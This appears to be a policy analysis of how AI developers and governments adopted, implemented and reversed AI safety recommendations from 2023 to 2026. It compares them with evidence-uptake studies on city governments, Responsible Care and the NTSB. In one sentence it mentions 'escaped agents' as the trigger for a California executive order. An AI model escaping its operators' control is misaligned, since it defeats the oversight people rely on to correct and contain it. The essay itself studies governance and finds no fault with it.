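Developers and governments have both acted on AI safety recommendations since 2023, and both have gone back on some of what they adopted. The table shows how far each of eight efforts got through four stages: endorsement, adoption, implementation and a changed decision.

| Measure proposed | Who decided | Furthest stage reached | Time from proposal to decision | Later reversal | Evidence that the recommendation mattered |
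|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks with a promise to pause | Developers | Changed decision: Anthropic's stronger safeguards in 2025 | None at Anthropic, which helped develop the idea; a few months at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after 29 months; others weakened theirs | Fairly good for the safeguards; none for a delayed release |
| Acting on capability tests before release | Developers | Changed decision: OpenAI's restrictions on GPT-6 Astra | Nearly three years from the first frameworks to the restrictions | None known for Astra | Fairly good for Astra; weak for Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra |
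| Pledges at the White House | Company leaders and two presidents | Partial implementation of the 2023 pledges; endorsement of the 2026 Accord | Unclear for 2023; 17 days from Amodei's essay to the Accord | None announced | Weak, since many signatories already did what they promised |
| Government testing before release | Presidents, agencies and British ministers | Implementation, through voluntary testing | Under Trump, more than a year of advice, then two months after the Mythos announcement | Trump repealed Biden's reporting duties; voluntary testing continued | Moderate for the May 2026 agreements; weak for the June order |
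| California's law on frontier models | Legislature and governor | Changed decision: several provisions of SB 53 | About three months from the first panel's report; mandatory audits still missing after two years | None since it passed | Moderate, and confined to details |
| The EU's code of practice | Expert drafters, the Commission and each company | Adoption, with implementation under way | Under a year of drafting | None for the code | Strong for the text; weak for what companies do |
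| Incident reporting | Legislatures in three states and the EU | Adoption; implementation unknown in California | About three months from the panel's report to California's law | New York cut its penalties before its law took effect | Weak, since several legislatures had the idea at about the same time |
| A pause or slower development | Developers and governments | No agreed pause; implementation of outside evaluators inside companies | No six-month pause after more than three years; about a month for METR's access to Anthropic | None yet for the evaluators | None for a long pause; hard to judge for the evaluators, whom Anthropic's own chief executive proposed |

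Developers changed a decision on both of the measures that they decided on alone, and there is fairly good evidence that the recommendations mattered. In politics, recommendations mostly changed the wording of laws and codes. But this comparison favors companies, because they make far more decisions that a recommendation could change. A leading developer makes a release decision every few months, while a legislature may pass one major law on frontier models in several years.

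These efforts are also well known partly because they had some effect, so they cannot show how often institutions take advice. Researchers in other fields have started from a full list of proposals or organisations and counted the failures as well as the successes.

### Uptake outside AI

DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed up all 73 trials that 30 American cities ran with the Behavioural Insights Team's North American office between 2015 and 2019. Most of the trials tested new wording for a letter or email, for example to get more people to pay traffic fines. City staff had helped design the messages and had dealt with any political objections before the trials began. From March 2021, the researchers spent a year asking each department whether it was using the version it had tested, and found that it was in 27 percent of cases.

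The trial results had little effect on which messages cities adopted. Cities adopted 30 percent of the messages that had clearly worked and 25 percent of those that seemed to have made things worse. Whether a city already sent a similar message mattered much more. Cities that did adopted the new wording in 14 of 21 cases, compared with 6 of 52 when the message had been created for the trial. Academics and behavioural experts had expected a gap of 11 percentage points, but it was 55.

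The gap was just as large within a single city and similar for online messages, which cost almost nothing to send. DellaVigna and colleagues therefore attribute it to inertia. A department that already sends a letter has the staff and routine for it and only needs to change the words. When the researchers asked city employees what would help them adopt successful messages, having leaders make it a priority came near the top and stronger evidence came near the bottom.

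AI safety measures cost more and have organised opponents, so the 27 percent figure is not a forecast for them. The finding about existing routines probably does apply to AI. SB 53, for example, lets developers report on a new model in the system card they would have published anyway. The study also suggests that better capability evaluations alone won't persuade legislators, since clear results barely affected whether even a cheap letter was adopted.

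There is also little support for the idea that firms are generally better than governments at adopting what works. In the earlier studies that DellaVigna and colleagues list, none of ten sites of an American car rental firm took up a new pricing scheme, and 14 percent of Pakistani football makers adopted a more efficient technology. Indian textile plants were using 46 percent of a set of recommended management practices nine years after consultants introduced them. For governments, the figures range from 27 percent in the American cities to 54 percent for policies that China tested regionally before deciding whether to extend them nationally. The ranges for firms and governments overlap, although the studies measure different things.

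A Brazilian experiment had a control group, which every AI case lacks. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) randomly selected 881 of 1,818 mayors due to attend a convention and invited them to a 45-minute session on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. About 38 percent of those invited came. Between 15 and 24 months later, 32 percent of municipalities in the control group sent such letters, and attending the session had raised the chance of doing so by 10 percentage points.

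Advice can therefore change what a government does. But judging by the control group, roughly three quarters of the municipalities that attended and sent letters would have sent them anyway. Without a control group, the session's organisers could have claimed credit for all of them. Institutes that count every company policy resembling their proposals may be overstating their influence in the same way.

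Reminder letters are cheap, bring in money and face little opposition, and a mayor can introduce them without much help. The result is therefore better evidence about how a company executive or agency head decides than about how a legislature does. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that a plain recommendation, without research behind it, might have worked as well.

The closest parallel to the developers' safety frameworks is Responsible Care, a programme the American chemical industry's trade association started in 1989, after the Bhopal disaster and other accidents damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared toxic emissions at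 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and adjusting for each plant's size and what it made.

Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some analyses they improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, perhaps because membership shielded them from criticism. King and Lenox caution that differences they could not measure may explain part of this. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half, and the programme may have put more pressure on companies outside it than on its members.

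American nuclear power also had an industry institute that set standards, but a government regulator could punish plants that ignored them. The institute twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers show that a company can act on a policy that carries no penalty, but the chemical industry's record suggests that a whole industry can't be relied on to do the same. AI may be easier to police because it has only a handful of leading developers, much as nuclear power had few operators. But those operators faced little competition, whereas AI developers face a great deal. King and Lenox's study would also be hard to repeat on AI companies, because the law required chemical plants to report their emissions and there is no comparable record of how dangerous each developer's models are.

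The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, has a much better record, although it can only recommend. NTSB (2007) reported some 12,600 recommendations in 40 years and an average acceptance rate of 82 percent. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), the rate stayed between 80.5 and 82.5 percent from 1988 to 2008. Because the rates vary so little, they are probably cumulative, and one bad year would barely change them.

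The rate also leaves out many recommendations that agencies have resisted but the Board has not yet closed. The Board itself decides whether a response is acceptable, according to NTSB's *Status Explanation*, and a recommendation can stay open for years before it counts as refused. In 2025 the Board closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, a success rate of 90 percent. But at the end of that year, according to NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), the Transportation Department's agencies and the Coast Guard had given unacceptable responses to another 197 that were still open. The Federal Aviation Administration accounted for 60 of these. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* found that nearly a quarter of the Board's recommendations to that agency since 2000 had either ended in an unacceptable response or been replaced by a newer recommendation.

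Even so, AI safety researchers would be glad to have figures this good. The Board makes most of its recommendations after establishing the cause of an accident, while researchers often warn of harm that has not happened yet. The Board also addresses each recommendation to a named recipient and tracks the response in a public database. A similar database for AI would cost little and would at least show which recommendations each recipient had refused.

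### Speed and the number of people who must agree

The NTSB's experience shows that a single official can act much faster than a legislature. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB issued urgent recommendations that March, and the Transportation Secretary acted on them immediately. The NTSB's final report, in January 2026, contained 50 recommendations. The Senate had passed a bill in December 2025, and the House passed a different one in April 2026, according to Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes*. The NTSB complained when Congress left for its August recess without agreeing on a final version.

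AI policy shows the same difference. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra within a day of concluding that the model might be Critical. The Trump administration also acted quickly, imposing export controls on Anthropic ten days after the president signed an order that made testing voluntary. SB 53, by contrast, had to pass both houses of California's legislature and then satisfy a governor who had vetoed its predecessor. The EU could not enforce its duties on general-purpose models until about two years after it passed the AI Act.

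The speed of a decision depends more on how many people must agree than on whether a company or a government is making it. Companies can also be slow when many people are involved. At Anthropic, Holden Karnofsky pushed for a year before the company replaced its scaling policy, and the ASL-3 safeguards required work from departments with other priorities.

When more people have to agree to a proposal, opponents have more chances to weaken it, as they did with SB 53. A developer's staff can also weaken a policy, but they do it in private, so outsiders see only the finished text.

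### Reversal, cost and penalties

Executive orders can be issued and cancelled quickly, though people often assume that governments act slowly and make lasting decisions, while companies act quickly and can change their minds. Biden's order on AI lasted less than 15 months, and his successor cancelled it in a day. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about twice as long, even though the company could have withdrawn it at any time.

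Statutes are harder to undo than company policies. California's SB 53 became law despite an attempt in Congress to forbid such laws, and the state legislature would have to pass another bill to repeal it. But legislators can loosen a law before it takes effect, when few people notice. New York cut the RAISE Act's penalties by 90%, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems.

A lasting statute can also depend on a document that is easy to change. SB 53's requirement that developers have a safety framework will probably remain in force after several governors have left office, but a developer can weaken the safeguards in its framework at any time, as long as it explains the change.

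A developer that adopts a safeguard pays for staff and computing power and loses sales, whereas a legislature mostly imposes costs on others. Its members mainly risk losing votes and donations. Politicians can therefore adopt demanding rules more easily than they can implement them, because implementation takes money from the public budget. The American testing centre, for example, has a small budget.

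California's legislature is more open than any developer about how it reaches decisions, but executive agencies are not. The White House, for example, kept its testing framework secret. Anthropic's public log of changes to its scaling policy is more informative than anything the administration has released about that framework.

California and the EU can now fine AI developers for breaking their own safety policies, whereas nobody can fine a legislature for ignoring expert advice. Until recently, fining developers for this was difficult too. California's maximum fine is trivial for the largest companies, but the EU's is significant because it rises with turnover. If King and Lenox are right about sanctions, the EU's rules should eventually have more effect than either set of White House promises, provided that the Commission is willing to impose a fine.

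### Outside evaluation in companies and legislatures

Researchers have pressed both companies and legislators to have outsiders test AI models, and they have met a different obstacle in each.

At the companies, outside evaluators have gained better access over time. Each step from the White House promises of 2023 to METR's arrangement with Anthropic in October 2026 needed only the developer's consent, which is probably why access improved fairly quickly. Progress stopped at the point where an evaluator's findings could block a launch, and no developer is known to have given an outside evaluator the power to delay one.

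In legislatures, the difficulty has been making evaluation compulsory. California rejected mandatory audits in 2024 and again in 2025, and its 2026 laws still do not require them. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie notes that Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, though only to check compliance. Connecticut settled for whistleblower protection and internal channels for reporting risks. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require audits or testing before release, but none had become law by late November 2026.

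The EU came closest to combining access for evaluators with a duty on companies to be assessed, although its code lets a company choose its own evaluator and sometimes skip the test. Elsewhere, Anthropic gives evaluators the best access, but it can withdraw that access. Illinois will impose the firmest duty, though its auditors will ask a much narrower question. The mandatory testing that California's second panel proposed would remove both weaknesses, but it could also take away developers' control over who tests their models and what the testers look for. It will probably meet at least as much opposition as the audits that legislators dropped from SB 53.

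### Four explanations of what gets adopted

One possible explanation is that companies and governments adopt recommendations that are cheap and easy to follow. Companies have been quickest to endorse measures that required little change, such as promises to do what they were already doing or a letter about tools that do not exist yet. But most of the American cities' messages were also cheap, and most were never used again. The release decisions fit this explanation worst, because OpenAI accepted weeks of delay to Astra and expensive monitoring. Counting the money OpenAI might have saved by preventing a cyberattack carried out with Astra would make the explanation impossible to disprove, since almost anything a company chooses to do could be called cheap on that basis.

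Triggering events explain the timing of several of these decisions. Trump's June order followed the Mythos announcement, Newsom's September order followed the escaped agents, and Responsible Care followed Bhopal. The responsible scaling policies of 2023 fit this pattern least well. ChatGPT had made people think about AI risk by then, but no accident or alarming test result stands out as the reason Anthropic published a policy that September. Events can also fail to produce a decision, as in Britain after Mythos.

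Having an existing practice to copy was the strongest predictor in the American cities, and it explains much of what AI laws contain. SB 53 and the EU's code both require frameworks like those the leading developers already had, and Illinois copied much of California's law. Government testing in the United States fits this pattern worst, because officials already had a working institute but gave the new programme to other agencies.

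An advocate inside the institution can help a recommendation get adopted. Karnofsky at Anthropic, Scott Wiener in California's senate and Yoshua Bengio among the EU's drafters helped turn proposals into policy text. DellaVigna and colleagues found that cities adopted 33 percent of the tested messages if the employee who had worked on the trial was still there, and 19 percent if not. Calls to slow down AI development fit this pattern least well, because even a chief executive's support does little for a measure that would give rivals a lead. Elon Musk and Sam Altman supported such calls, but their companies went on releasing more capable models.

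These explanations are hard to separate with only eight cases. SB 53 was inexpensive for the leading developers to comply with, matched what they already did and had Wiener's support, so its passage cannot show which of the three mattered most.

### How companies and governments influence each other

Some recommendations have become law through companies that adopted them first. By 2025, for example, the leading companies were already using safety frameworks, so legislators could require them without having to invent them, and those companies could hardly call the idea unworkable. But the laws kept the frameworks' main weakness, which is that each developer largely decides how much risk to accept.

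Governments also influence company policies, including by not acting. Anthropic cited the lack of federal progress on safety as one reason for dropping its promise to pause. The company's handling of Mythos then helped persuade the administration to act, and in June the administration used its powers against Anthropic.

Developers also ask for rules that would bind their rivals. OpenAI called for mandatory testing in June 2026, Anthropic asked for a government power to block releases, and both supported the audit law in Illinois. Research on the chemical industry suggests why. King and Lenox found that larger companies, better-known ones and those that depended most on chemicals were more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's self-regulation program. These companies had the most to lose if another company's accident damaged the industry's reputation. A leading AI developer is in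 a similar position, so its call for regulation can be both sincere and self-interested.

A company's support for a rule is more convincing when the rule would make the company change its own behaviour. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is not very convincing by this standard, since the company said the bill would formalise what it already did. Anthropic's proposal to let the government block releases is more convincing, because officials could use the power against the company's own models.

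Trade groups usually argue for less regulation than these two developers say they want. The removal of audits from SB 53 is the best evidence that lobbying weakened a bill. It is harder to tell whose views the lobbyists represented, because a developer can praise a bill in public while an industry association works to weaken it. Outsiders may never learn which result the developer preferred.

AI companies and investors also spend money on elections. In August 2025, backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million in commitments. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

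The effect of this money is hard to trace. New York weakened the RAISE Act after the fund began its campaign, but the state was also bringing the law closer to California's, which explains the change at least as well. The fund's larger effect may be on legislators elsewhere, who can see what happened to Bores and decide not to introduce a bill.
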